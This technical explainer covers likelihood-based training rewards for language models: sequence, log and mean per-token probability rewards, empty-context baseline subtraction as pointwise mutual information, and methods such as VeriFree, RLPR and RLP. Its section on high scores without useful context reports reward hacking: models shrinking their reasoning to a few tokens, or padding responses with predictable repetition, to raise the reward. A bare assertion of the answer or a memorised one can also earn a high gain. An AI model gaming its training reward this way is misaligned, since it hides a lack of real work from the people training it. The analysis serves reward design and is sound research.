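# Empty-context and baseline-subtracted controls for likelihood-based rewards

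## How a known answer's likelihood becomes a reward

Likelihood-based rewards are training signals for language models. The model in training produces some text, usually a chain of reasoning but sometimes a plan or a set of retrieved passages, and a language model then measures how probable a known answer is after that text. The more probable the answer, the larger the reward. An empty-context control repeats the measurement without the text and subtracts the result, so the reward measures only the improvement due to the text.

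The model being trained is the *policy*, and the text it writes is the *generated context*, z. The known answer is the *target*, y\*. The model that assigns the probability is the *scorer*. It may be the policy itself, an older copy of it, or a separate model with fixed weights.

### Reference answers without a checker

Most open reasoning models learn from a simpler signal. A program extracts the final answer from the model's output, compares it with a reference answer, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For coding tasks, it runs the model's code against tests. Reinforcement learning then makes outputs that scored 1 more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists exact answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers as the usual tools.

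These checkers work only where a rule can decide whether two answers are the same. A naive string comparison, for example, treats "8/5" and "1.6" as different answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. On average, rule-based checkers accept 86 to 93 percent of correct answers in mathematics but only 35 to 58 percent in general science, so a model can often get no reward for a correct science answer. A second language model acting as judge handles differences in wording better but makes errors of its own. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon.

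Many of these tasks have a reference answer, such as a sentence from the answer key for a chemistry question or a published proof for a theorem, but no reliable way to decide whether another answer is equivalent. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) places creative writing and open-ended question answering in the same position, with the added difficulty that several different answers may be good. A likelihood-based reward avoids the comparison because it measures only how probable the reference has become, not the answer the policy would have given.

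### Scoring a target token by token

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens before. To generate text, software draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and repeats. The same probabilities can also score text that already exists. For a prompt x, a generated context z and a target of n tokens, the probability of the whole target is a product of n factors, so its logarithm is a sum:

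$$\log \pi(y^* \mid x, z) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})$$

Here π is the scorer and $y^*_{<t}$ is the target tokens before position t. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A target to which the scorer assigns probability 1 has a log-likelihood of 0, and any less probable target has a negative log-likelihood. For example, three tokens at probability 0.5 each give about −2.08 nats.

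The scorer receives the reference tokens and assigns each one a probability conditioned on the reference tokens before it, $y^*_{<t}$, even where it would have written something else. This is called *teacher forcing*. In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) describe a typical procedure, which is to cut the policy's output just before the box that holds its final answer, put the reference answer in the box, and feed the edited text back to the model. As Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, one pass through the network gives all n probabilities without sampling an answer.

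Teacher forcing can also give the later tokens of a target a high probability even when the policy would almost never have generated the tokens before them. This happens because each token's probability is computed given the correct preceding tokens, even if the model would have gotten the first one wrong.

### Three raw rewards

A raw likelihood reward uses these probabilities directly, with nothing subtracted. Three forms dominate the literature.

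The first is the *sequence probability*:

$$R_{\text{prob}} = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

This is the reward in VeriFree, the method that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, proposed. It has an exact relation to the checker it replaces. Suppose only one answer string counts as correct, and the model draws its answer y after writing z. The expected 0-or-1 reward is then

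$$\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}[y = y^*] = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

because every term except the one for y\* is zero. VeriFree's reward equals the expected rate at which the model, having written z, would match the reference exactly. If that rate is 0.3, a checker returns 1 on about three draws in ten and 0 on the rest, while VeriFree returns 0.3 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient estimate never has a higher variance than the checker's. The equality needs two things, though: exact matching (so "1.6" earns nothing when the reference is "8/5"), and a scorer that is the same model as the policy. With a separate frozen scorer, the number is that other model's matching rate.

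The second form is the *log-probability*:

$$R_{\log} = \log \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

The answer's log-probability ranks the contexts for one prompt in the same order as its sequence probability but spaces them differently. Raising the probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds only 0.0009 on the probability scale but 2.3 nats on the log scale, the same log-scale gain as raising it from 0.1 to 1.

The third is the *mean per-token probability*, which Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use:

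$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \pi(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})$$

Yu and colleagues wanted a score that would not become very low because of a single unlikely token, such as an unexpected synonym. In their example, the first token of a three-token target has probability 0.01 after one context and 0.05 after another, while the other two tokens stay at 0.7 and 0.9. The three rewards are as follows.

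| Raw reward | First token at 0.01 | First token at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.0063 | 0.0315 |
| Log-probability (nats) | −5.07 | −3.46 |
| Mean per-token probability | 0.537 | 0.550 |

The sequence probability grows fivefold while the mean barely moves. How a reward combines the tokens matters even more when targets differ in length.

For short answers, the choice of reward seems to make little difference. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems, and measured how often its most likely answer was correct. The untrained model reached 17 percent. Training with a 0-or-1 checker raised this to 42.7 percent, with the log-probability to 43.3, with the mean per-token probability to 44.0 and with the sequence probability to 44.2. For long answers such as written proofs, the probability of reproducing the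 whole text word for word is practically zero after any context, so the sequence probability gave the model nothing to learn from, and the model improved only with the other two probability-based rewards. Zhou and colleagues had kept their training targets under seven tokens.

### One training step

The training loop is the same for all three. At each step in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the policy writes eight responses, called *rollouts*, to each of 16 questions. The software then replaces the policy's own answer in each rollout with the reference answer and computes the rollout's reward in one scoring pass.

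A reward of 0.4 means little in isolation. It is poor for an easy question and excellent for a hard one. The usual remedy is to compare rollouts only with others for the same prompt. The *group-relative advantage* of rollout i, in a group of G, is its reward minus the average reward of the rest:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

A common variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), instead subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. For four rollouts with rewards 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the formula above gives advantages of about 0.53, 0.13, −0.27 and −0.40, which sum to zero. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the first two rollouts and lowers it for the last two, in proportion to each advantage. When Zhou and colleagues dropped this comparison in an ablation on a smaller model, final accuracy fell by more than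 three percent.

When the policy is also the scorer, the update often has a second part. Because the reward depends on the policy's own weights, a step can increase it either by making good contexts more likely or by making the target more likely after whatever context precedes it. The latter amounts to ordinary supervised training on the answer. VeriFree weights this training by the probability of the target, so poor contexts contribute little, but with the log-probability reward the weight is always 1. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example in which the reasoning ends at 7 apples but the correct answer is 6. The update still makes the model more likely to write "6" after that reasoning. Piao and Park avoid the issue by treating the reward as a fixed number, so that only the policy's own output drives the update.

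### High scores without a useful context

There is some evidence that the policy learns to write better contexts this way. Zhou and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model trained with VeriFree scored 67.2 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 65.9 for the same model trained with a learned checker and 59.8 before training. During the VeriFree training, the average probability of the reference answer and the test accuracy rose together, with a correlation of 0.82. But this correlation is between averages over one model's training run, so it does not show that a high score on a particular rollout is due to the text of that rollout.

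Kwiatkowski and colleagues, however, found that the log-probability reward can improve without any contribution from reasoning. When they trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama on mathematical proofs with this reward, the average log-likelihood per target token rose from −1.287 to −1.112, while the generated context shrank from 474 tokens to about nine, including formatting. A model they trained to write the proofs directly, without reasoning, reached −1.113.

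This kind of problem is called a *reward hack*, an output that scores high without doing what the reward's designers meant to encourage. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves the term for exploits of the reward or the measurement. The wider category is specification gaming, where a system satisfies the letter of any objective but misses its purpose. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and they show that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this requires one of the two rewards to be constant. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flaws in the reward itself from bugs in the training environment, and the usual remedy for a flawed reward is to change what the system is rewarded for.

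Likelihood is easy to inflate. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model received a bonus when its own response was probable given the request. Average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, while the rated quality of the responses fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The responses had become more than three times as long and highly repetitive, since repetition is easy to predict. Scoring a fixed reference answer prevents this particular exploit, because the policy cannot rewrite that answer, but the reason for a high score can still be unclear.

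Suppose a scorer gives the target "yes" a probability of 0.80 for the prompt "Is 2,027 a prime number?" before any reasoning is added to the context, perhaps because questions of this form tend to have that answer. A rollout that tries every possible prime divisor raises the probability to 0.98, while another that digresses into the history of number theory leaves it at 0.80. For the prompt "What is 37 × 58?", the target "2146" starts at 0.001, and some untidy but useful working raises it to 0.40. On any of the raw rewards, the digression scores higher than the multiplication. The answer "yes" scores high almost regardless of the context, so its high score is not evidence that the context helped.

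Real models do rely on such prior expectations. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) examined how a language model decodes shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. For one cipher, when the model's written steps were wrong, its final answer was still correct 55 percent of the time if the correct answer was probable text, and 19 percent if it was improbable. For another cipher, the figures were 34 percent and 1 percent. The model was recovering probable answers in spite of its reasoning, but a likelihood reward would have credited that reasoning.

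The proposed control is to score the target again with the generated context removed. This *no-context baseline* is $\log \pi(y^* \mid x)$, and the difference is the *gain*:

$$\text{gain} = \log \pi(y^* \mid x, z) - \log \pi(y^* \mid x)$$

In the example, the digression has a gain of exactly 0 nats, the search for divisors about 0.20, and the multiplication about 5.99, so the three are now ranked in a sensible order. In information-theoretic terms, the gain is the scorer's estimate of the pointwise mutual information between context and target, given the prompt.

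Researchers used baseline comparisons to study models before using them in training. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) tested the language model Gopher on multiple-choice questions with the question removed, to see how well it could score by picking the answer that was most probable on its own. *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (2024) compared the probability of correct answers to school mathematics problems with and without a written rationale, and found that they were much more probable with one on all three models tested. Yu and colleagues made the subtraction part of the reward, arguing that the question and the reference answer also influence the raw score. *RLP* (2025) applies the subtraction to the next token of ordinary text during pretraining.

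## What the subtraction measures and what it removes

As a difference of two logarithms, the gain is also the logarithm of a ratio:

$$\text{gain} = \log \frac{\pi(y^* \mid x, z)}{\pi(y^* \mid x)}$$

The baseline-subtracted reward depends only on the factor by which the generated context multiplies the target's probability. A doubling gives a reward of 0.69 nats, whatever the starting probability.

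### The gain as pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were independent. For a context and a target, given the prompt, it is

$$\text{PMI}(z; y^* \mid x) = \log \frac{p(z, y^* \mid x)}{p(z \mid x)\, p(y^* \mid x)}$$

The numerator equals $p(z \mid x)\, p(y^* \mid x, z)$. The factor $p(z \mid x)$ cancels, and replacing p with the scorer's probabilities π then gives the gain. Averaging PMI over all context-target pairs, weighted by their joint probability, gives the mutual information between context and target.

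*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses the same log ratio to measure how much support a piece of reasoning adds for an answer. PMI can also be computed between other pairs. In *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) computed it between a retrieved document and the question, and found that it correlates with the accuracy of the model's answers. Their version needs no reference answer, so it cannot measure how much a document helps with a particular target answer.

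PMI is symmetric, so in theory the gain also equals the increase in the context's log-probability once the answer is known. *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026) scores reasoning steps in this reverse direction. Key numerical transformations and logical connectives scored high, while filler templates and repetition scored low. In practice, a language model computes the two directions separately, on differently ordered text, so the two values can differ.

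### Four contexts for one target

In this example, the target has two tokens. Without any generated context, the scorer gives the first token a probability of 0.2 and the second, after the correct first one, 0.5, so the whole target has a probability of 0.1. The table shows the effect of four contexts. Because the log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, the gain splits into a part for each token (rounded separately here).

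| Context | Token probabilities | Target probability | Gain, first token | Gain, second token | Total gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reasoning | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 0.59 | 1.69 |
| B: bare assertion of the answer | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.59 | 0.68 | 2.27 |
| C: filler in the right format | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| D: misleading text | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.69 | 0.00 | −0.69 |

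Context A made the target 5.4 times as probable. That is good evidence that something in the text helped the scorer predict the target, but not that the reasoning is valid. An argument with two errors that cancel, or a text that happens to mention the right number, could have the same effect.

Context B has the highest gain of the four, 2.27 nats, although it contains no reasoning. The gain accurately measures how far the scorer's prediction moved, and a scorer that reads the answer will usually repeat it. The gain does not show whether the policy computed the answer inside the network, remembered it or guessed. Researchers who evaluate written explanations have had the same problem. *Measuring Adversarial Datasets* (2023) describes a metric, REV, that counts only the relevant information in an explanation beyond what the input or the label already contains. The plain gain does not subtract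 the information in the label.

Context C has no relevant content, but it still multiplies the target's probability by 2.7, and its gain on the second token is identical to A's. The passes with and without a context differ in format as well as content, so the subtraction measures the effect of both. If A and C share a format, the difference between their gains, 0.69 nats, might be a fairer measure of the effect of A's content. That difference is entirely on the first token.

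Context D halves the probability of the first token. The reference answer is less probable than it was with no context, but this does not prove that D is wrong. Correct reasoning would also lower the reference's probability if it led to a differently worded answer or if the reference itself were mistaken.

### Information that a scorer can use

All these numbers are computed from the scorer's probabilities, which may be far from the true probabilities. The difference matters because the true mutual information is zero for most generated reasoning.

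If the policy writes z from the prompt x alone, without access to the answer y\*, then z contains no information about y\* beyond what x contains. Formally, z and y\* are independent given x, so $p(y^* \mid x, z) = p(y^* \mid x)$ and the true PMI is 0 for every context. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) proves a version of this for systems that diagnose a student's misconceptions in algebra. A chain of thought that a model generates only from the data at hand and random sampling adds no information about the misconception, but a new response from the student can.

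The gain can still be large, as the multiplication 37 × 58 shows. The question alone determines the answer, so a predictor with unlimited computation would immediately give "2146" a probability of 1. In the earlier example, written working had a gain of 5.99 nats because the scorer could not reliably do the multiplication in a single step. The gain therefore measures how far the context made up for the scorer's limits. Retrieved passages differ because they may contain facts that the prompt does not determine.

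The theory that fits this situation is *V-information*, or usable information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduced. They replace the ideal predictor with a *predictive family* V, a restricted set of functions that an observer is able to use. Each function f takes an input, or an empty input ∅, and returns a probability distribution over Y. The definitions are

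$$H_V(Y) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\right], \qquad H_V(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[Z](Y)\right]$$

$$I_V(Z \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid Z)$$

V-information is the lowest average loss that any function in a family V can reach without the input, minus the lowest that any can reach with it. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

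Xu and colleagues use encryption as their main example. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its subject as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it is nearly useless to an ordinary language-processing model. Decryption raises the usable information from about zero without adding any new data. Mutual information cannot rise this way, because under the data processing inequality of classical information theory, no processing of a variable can increase its information about another. Xu and colleagues describe their measure as violating the inequality, whereas *Data Checklist* (2024) does not count this as a violation, because processing only makes existing information more usable. They differ only in wording, and on either account a chain of reasoning can add usable information to a prompt that already determines the answer.

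Usable information is also asymmetric, unlike PMI. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) stresses that the amount Z provides about Y generally differs from the amount Y provides about Z. This is one reason to expect the reversed score in *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* to give different results.

A reward needs a value for each rollout, not an average. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, supplied one, *pointwise V-information* (PVI):

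$$\text{PVI}(z \to y) = \log g'[z](y) - \log g[\varnothing](y)$$

Here g′ is the best model in the family for predicting Y from the input, and g is the best model for predicting it from nothing. PVI averages to V-information, just as PMI averages to mutual information. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same network, one on inputs with their labels and the other on empty strings with the same labels. When they did this with BERT on three text-classification datasets, the examples BERT classified correctly had a mean PVI 2.45 to 3.03 bits higher than the examples it got wrong (a bit is 0.69 nats).

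The gain has the same form as PVI, with the prompt added to both terms, but it usually comes from a single scorer not fitted to either condition. If the scorer was trained on few examples of answering without reasoning, its no-context probability will be too low and the gain too high. If it was trained on few examples of answering after a long text, its with-context probability will be too low, and so will the gain.

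Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments roughly compare models trained for the condition in which they were tested. After log-probability training on the MATH problems, their Llama model gave the reference answers an average log-probability of −0.79 nats per token following its reasoning. A copy fine-tuned to answer directly reached −0.97, so by this measure reasoning added about 0.18 nats per token. For a Qwen model of the same size, the figures were −0.44 and −0.69, a difference of 0.25. These differences only approximate V-information, because they depend on how close each training run came to the best possible model.

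Another reason not to take the PMI interpretation too literally is that a language model computes the no-context probability in a separate pass, in which the answer follows the prompt directly. In a single consistent joint distribution, that probability would equal the average of $\pi(y^* \mid x, z)$ over all the contexts the model might write. If the policy wrote contexts A to D equally often, this average would be 0.46, but the direct pass gives 0.1.

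This inconsistency is what makes a positive average gain possible. The average of a set of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

$$\mathbb{E}_z[\text{gain}] \le \log \frac{\mathbb{E}_z[\pi(y^* \mid x, z)]}{\pi(y^* \mid x)}$$

*RLP* proves this bound. For the four contexts, the average gain is 1.06 nats and the bound is 1.52. If the model's probabilities were consistent, the ratio would be 1 and the bound 0, so the model's own contexts could not have a positive average gain.

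### Expected gain and cross-entropy

The gain also has a direct interpretation as an improvement in prediction. The *cross-entropy* of a predictor q, on data from the distribution p, is its average loss:

$$\text{CE}(p, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\log q(y)\right]$$

This is the quantity that ordinary language-model training reduces. Now fix a prompt x and a context z, and let y come from the true distribution of answers, $p^*(\cdot \mid x)$. The expected gain equals the reduction in cross-entropy due to the context:

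$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}[\text{gain}] = \text{CE}\left(p^*, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\right) - \text{CE}\left(p^*, \pi(\cdot \mid x, z)\right)$$

The proof takes two lines. The expectation of a difference is the difference of the expectations:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}[\text{gain}] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x, z)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The first term on the right is $-\text{CE}(p^*, \pi(\cdot \mid x, z))$ and the second is $-\text{CE}(p^*, \pi(\cdot \mid x))$, by the definition of cross-entropy. Substituting them gives the identity, which appears as Proposition 1 in *RLP* for the case where the target is the next token of a text.

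The identity holds even if the scorer is inaccurate, but only if the policy writes z without knowledge of y. Otherwise, y no longer follows $p^*(\cdot \mid x)$ once z is fixed. A policy that has seen the same reference answers many times in training may only partly meet this condition, because its weights can retain the answers.

Cross-entropy is the sum of two terms, the entropy of the data and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predictor's distribution is from the true one. The entropy is the same in both passes and cancels. What remains is

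$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}[\text{gain}] = \text{KL}\left(p^* \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\right) - \text{KL}\left(p^* \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, z)\right)$$

The second divergence is never negative, so the expected gain from a context is at most the first divergence, which is the error in the scorer's original prediction.

For example, suppose a passage continues with "left" half the time and "right" the other half, and the scorer gives each word a probability of 0.25 without context. One context raises "left" to 0.98 and lowers "right" to 0.01. Its gain is 1.37 nats when the text continues with "left" and −3.22 when it continues with "right", for an average of −0.93. Another context raises both words to 0.5. Its gain is 0.69 nats in either case, which is the highest average any context can achieve here. A reward based on a single reference answer would favour the first context whenever the reference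 is "left", so the penalty for unjustified confidence appears only over many examples.

### The ceiling, and gains below zero

No probability exceeds 1, so $\log \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$ is at most 0 and

$$\text{gain} \le -\log \pi(y^* \mid x)$$

The target's no-context probability sets an upper limit on the reward, regardless of what the policy writes. In the four-context example, the limit is 2.30 nats, and the bare assertion reached 99 percent of it.

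A target that is already likely without context can gain little from it. The answer "yes" in the prime-number example had a no-context probability of 0.80, so the most it could gain was 0.22 nats. The search for divisors gained 0.20 nats, about 91 percent of that maximum. The multiplication gained 5.99 of a possible 6.91 nats, about 87 percent. By this measure the divisor search was slightly better, although its gain was about thirty times smaller. Gains from different prompts therefore do not measure the quality of reasoning on a common scale. A low gain may mean that the context was useless or that the target was already likely without it.

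The maximum possible gain is probably low for many questions. *Think or Not?* (2025) tracked the answers of the reasoning model QwQ-32B as it reasoned and describes an "intuitive prior" toward the correct answer before the steps begin. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the model's uncertainty fell rapidly in the early stages. Much of the later reasoning on such questions would therefore add little further gain.

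The gain has no corresponding floor, because a context can drive the target's probability arbitrarily close to zero. A negative gain does not always mean a wrong answer. A target whose probability drops from 0.95 to 0.90 has a gain of −0.05 nats and is still by far the most probable answer.

A mistaken reference can produce a strongly negative value. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the examples with the lowest PVI in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled for grammatical acceptability, were mislabelled, and they suggest using PVI to find such errors. "Cynthia chewed" had one of the lowest scores, at −3.51 bits, and the dataset labels it unacceptable. In training, a mistaken reference would penalise the policy for reasoning well.

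The mere presence of a context can also lower the score. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, their models predicted the correct answer better directly after the question than after a chain of thought they had generated. They suspected that the models were not used to an answer in that position. To test this, they fine-tuned a model on reference answers placed after its own reasoning, without training the reasoning. In later reinforcement learning on proofs, the reasoning stabilised at around 100 to 200 tokens instead of shrinking to almost nothing. That fits their suspicion, although the final predictions were no better than those of a model that answered directly.

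V-information itself cannot be negative, because Xu and colleagues require predictive families to have a property they call *optional ignorance*. For any prediction the family can make, it must also contain a function that makes that prediction whatever the input. The best function in the family can therefore ignore an unhelpful input and do no worse than without it. A fixed scorer cannot ignore the context, since every token enters its computation, so the gain can be negative on average as well as for single examples, as it was for the untrained models of Kwiatkowski and colleagues.

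### What cancels between the two passes

The raw log-likelihood of a target contains more than the effect of the context. It splits exactly into three parts:

$$\log \pi(y^* \mid x, z) = \underbrace{\log \pi(y^*)}_{\text{target alone}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(y^* \mid x)}{\pi(y^*)}}_{\text{added by the prompt}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(y^* \mid x, z)}{\pi(y^* \mid x)}}_{\text{gain}}$$

Suppose a scorer assigns "Canberra" a probability of one in a million on its own, 0.9 after the question "What is the capital of Australia?", and 0.99 when a relevant encyclopedia passage is added. The three parts of the final log-probability are −13.82, 13.71 and 0.10 nats. Subtracting the no-context baseline removes the first two and leaves the 0.10 nats contributed by the passage.

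The first part reflects how common the target is as a piece of text. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, show how strongly this can affect a score. When the question was which nation in North America is the most populous, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When they replaced "USA" with the rarer "U.S. of A.", "Canada" became the more probable answer. Different names for the same thing compete for a limited amount of probability, and a rare form gets little of it even when it is correct.

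Holtzman and colleagues corrected each answer's probability by dividing it by the answer's probability after a short generic phrase, such as "? the answer is:". With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, from 33.2 to 58.0 percent, and on CommonsenseQA from 61.0 to 66.7 percent. But on the easier part of ARC, another science test, accuracy fell from 73.5 to 63.3 percent. An answer's familiarity may sometimes be evidence in its favour, and the division removes that evidence. Holtzman and colleagues also found that probability estimates with no preceding text "vary wildly", because language models do not learn to score isolated fragments.

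Their correction replaces the question with a generic phrase, so it removes only the first part. The gain keeps the question in both passes, so it also removes the second part, which includes how easy the question is. If most models could answer correctly at once, the no-context probability is already high, and the gain doesn't attribute it to the context. The second part also includes any answer that the scorer has memorised and can recall from the question alone.

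Subtracting the no-context baseline removes the effect of memorised answers only if the scorer has memorised them too. If the policy has learned the reference answers during training but a frozen scorer has not, the scorer's no-context probability stays low. When the policy then writes the answer into the scorer's context, the whole gain comes from memorisation. Even when one model is both policy and scorer, it may give a memorised answer a higher probability after a few sentences of text than directly after the question, and that difference counts as gain.

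Much of a longer target is predictable from the prompt and the preceding target tokens. After "United" in the name of a country, "States" is likely with or without a chain of reasoning. The same is true of closing brackets, the unit the question asked for, and the stock phrases of a proof. Tokens with nearly the same probability in both passes add almost nothing to the gain, so it comes mostly from the tokens that the context affects.

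Both passes need to contain the prompt so that the gain isolates the information the context adds. *Conditional probing* (2021) compares two methods that differ in this way for experiments on a network's internal representations. One method measures how well a small model predicts a property from the representation and subtracts how well it does so from a simpler baseline input. The other gives the small model the baseline input in both measurements and adds the representation in only one of them. Only the second method isolates the new information, because a representation that repeats the baseline then has no advantage. The gain follows the second design, so for an ideal scorer, a context that merely restates the question would have a gain of zero, whereas a score from the context alone would count everything it had copied.

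## Reward designs that subtract a no-context score

Several training methods use a baseline-subtracted score as the reward. They differ in which model computes each score, whether they compare probabilities or log-probabilities, and how they transform the difference before using it to train the policy. For outputs with many steps, some replace the bare-prompt baseline with a moving one, so that each step is scored relative to the steps before it.

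### A difference of probabilities

In RLPR, the method of Yu and colleagues, the policy is its own scorer. For each rollout, the software computes r, the mean per-token probability of the reference answer after the reasoning. It then scores the same answer directly after the question, without the reasoning, which gives a base score r′. The reward is

$$\hat{r} = \min\left(1, \max(0,\, r - r')\right)$$

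Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so their difference cannot exceed 1, and the clipping only turns negative differences into zeros.

This reward is a difference of probabilities, so it does not estimate pointwise mutual information. For the two-token target in the previous section, the mean no-context probability is 0.35. Contexts A to D would earn 0.40 (reasoning), 0.635 (bare assertion), 0.25 (filler) and 0 (misleading text). The contexts rank in the same order as they do by gain, but the misleading text now earns the same reward as a text with no effect.

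Improvements on different prompts can rank differently by probability than by log-probability. For a single-token target, a rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.9 earns over forty times the RLPR reward of a rise from 0.001 to 0.01, although its log-probability gain is only about a quarter as large. Before any normalisation within the group, RLPR therefore gives little reward for early progress on a hard question.

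The floor at zero can also hide differences between rollouts. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that their untrained models predicted answers better without reasoning than with it. If that holds for every rollout on a prompt, all the RLPR rewards are zero. Yu and colleagues drop prompts whose rewards have a low standard deviation, with a cut-off that follows a moving average during training. They intended this to remove questions that are too easy or too hard, but it would also remove these prompts.

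They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions, with eight rollouts per question, and tested it on four general benchmarks and three mathematical ones. The table gives average accuracy in percent. General Reasoner, an earlier method, gets its reward from a learned checker with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Reward | Four general tests | All seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
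| None | – | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| VeriFree | Sequence probability | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| General Reasoner | Learned checker | 54.8 | 52.0 |
| Rule-based baseline | Rule-based checker | 54.7 | 52.6 |
| RLPR | Mean probability minus base score | 56.1 | 53.6 |

RLPR's lead over the rule-based checker is one point here, 0.7 points for a small Gemma model, and 3.8 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. VeriFree is further behind, but it differs from RLPR in several ways besides the missing baseline, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of subtraction. Removing only the subtraction lowered RLPR's score by 2.7 points on the science benchmark TheoremQA and 2.4 points on the Minerva mathematics test. On mathematical training data, where a checker already worked, adding the probability reward to the rule-based reward raised TheoremQA from 44.8 to 48.8 percent but lowered Minerva from 50.0 to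 49.0 percent.

Yu and colleagues also checked the reward against human judgement. They sampled eight responses per question from a separate, publicly released model, had annotators mark each one correct or incorrect, and kept 50 mathematical and 50 general questions that had both correct and incorrect responses. For each reward, they computed the AUC, the probability that the reward ranks a randomly chosen correct response above an incorrect one for the same question, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

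The rule-based checker scored 0.95 on mathematics but only 0.61 on general questions, while the learned checker scored 0.92 and 0.69. The mean probability beat the learned checker by at least 2 percent on mathematics and 20 percent on general questions. Even a scorer with half a billion parameters did better than the learned checker on both. These results are good evidence that the reference answer's probability tracks correctness, but they aren't evidence for the subtraction, because all eight responses to a question share one base score, and subtracting it from each leaves their order unchanged.

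### One token of ordinary text

*RLP*, from a group mostly at NVIDIA, stays closest to the gain as defined earlier. Its training data are ordinary documents, with no questions or reference answers. At a random position in a document, the model writes several separate thoughts (16 in most of the experiments), each up to 2,048 tokens long. The target is the single token that comes next in the document. The current network scores that token after each thought, and a lagged copy of the network scores it with no thought:

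$$r(z) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z) - \log \bar{p}_\phi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here θ is the current weights and φ is the copy's weights. After every update, the copy moves 0.1 percent of the way toward the current weights, a lag meant to discourage reward hacking. After 200 updates, the length of some of the experiments, the starting weights still make up 82 percent of the copy.

Because the two scores come from different weights, the reward has two parts:

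$$r(z) = \log \frac{p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z)}{p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})} + \log \frac{p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\bar{p}_\phi(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

The left-hand part is the gain under the current model. The right-hand part is how much better or worse the current model is than the copy at predicting the token with no thought. This difference doesn't depend on the particular thought.

The reward is not clipped, so a thought that makes the token less likely gets a negative reward. For a group of G thoughts, the software subtracts the group's mean reward from each thought's reward and multiplies the result by G/(G − 1), which is equivalent to subtracting the mean reward of the other thoughts. The update treats the reward as a constant and changes only the probabilities of the thought tokens. Training includes no ordinary next-token loss.

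On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, training on a billion tokens of general text raised the overall average on mathematics and science tests from 30.32 to 36.03 percent. Ordinary next-token training on the same text reached 30.85 percent. The mathematics averages used in these figures divide the sum of five test scores by six. Dividing by five instead gives overall averages of 31.94 percent for the original model, 38.14 percent after the first kind of training and 32.91 percent after next-token training. The first kind of training still gives a relative improvement of 19 percent over the original model.

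Most of RLP's advantage over next-token training came from science. The two scored within about a point of each other in mathematics, but next-token training lowered the science average from 34.50 to 32.01, while RLP raised it to 39.68. After all the models went through the same supervised and reinforcement training, RLP still led next-token training by 2.6 points.

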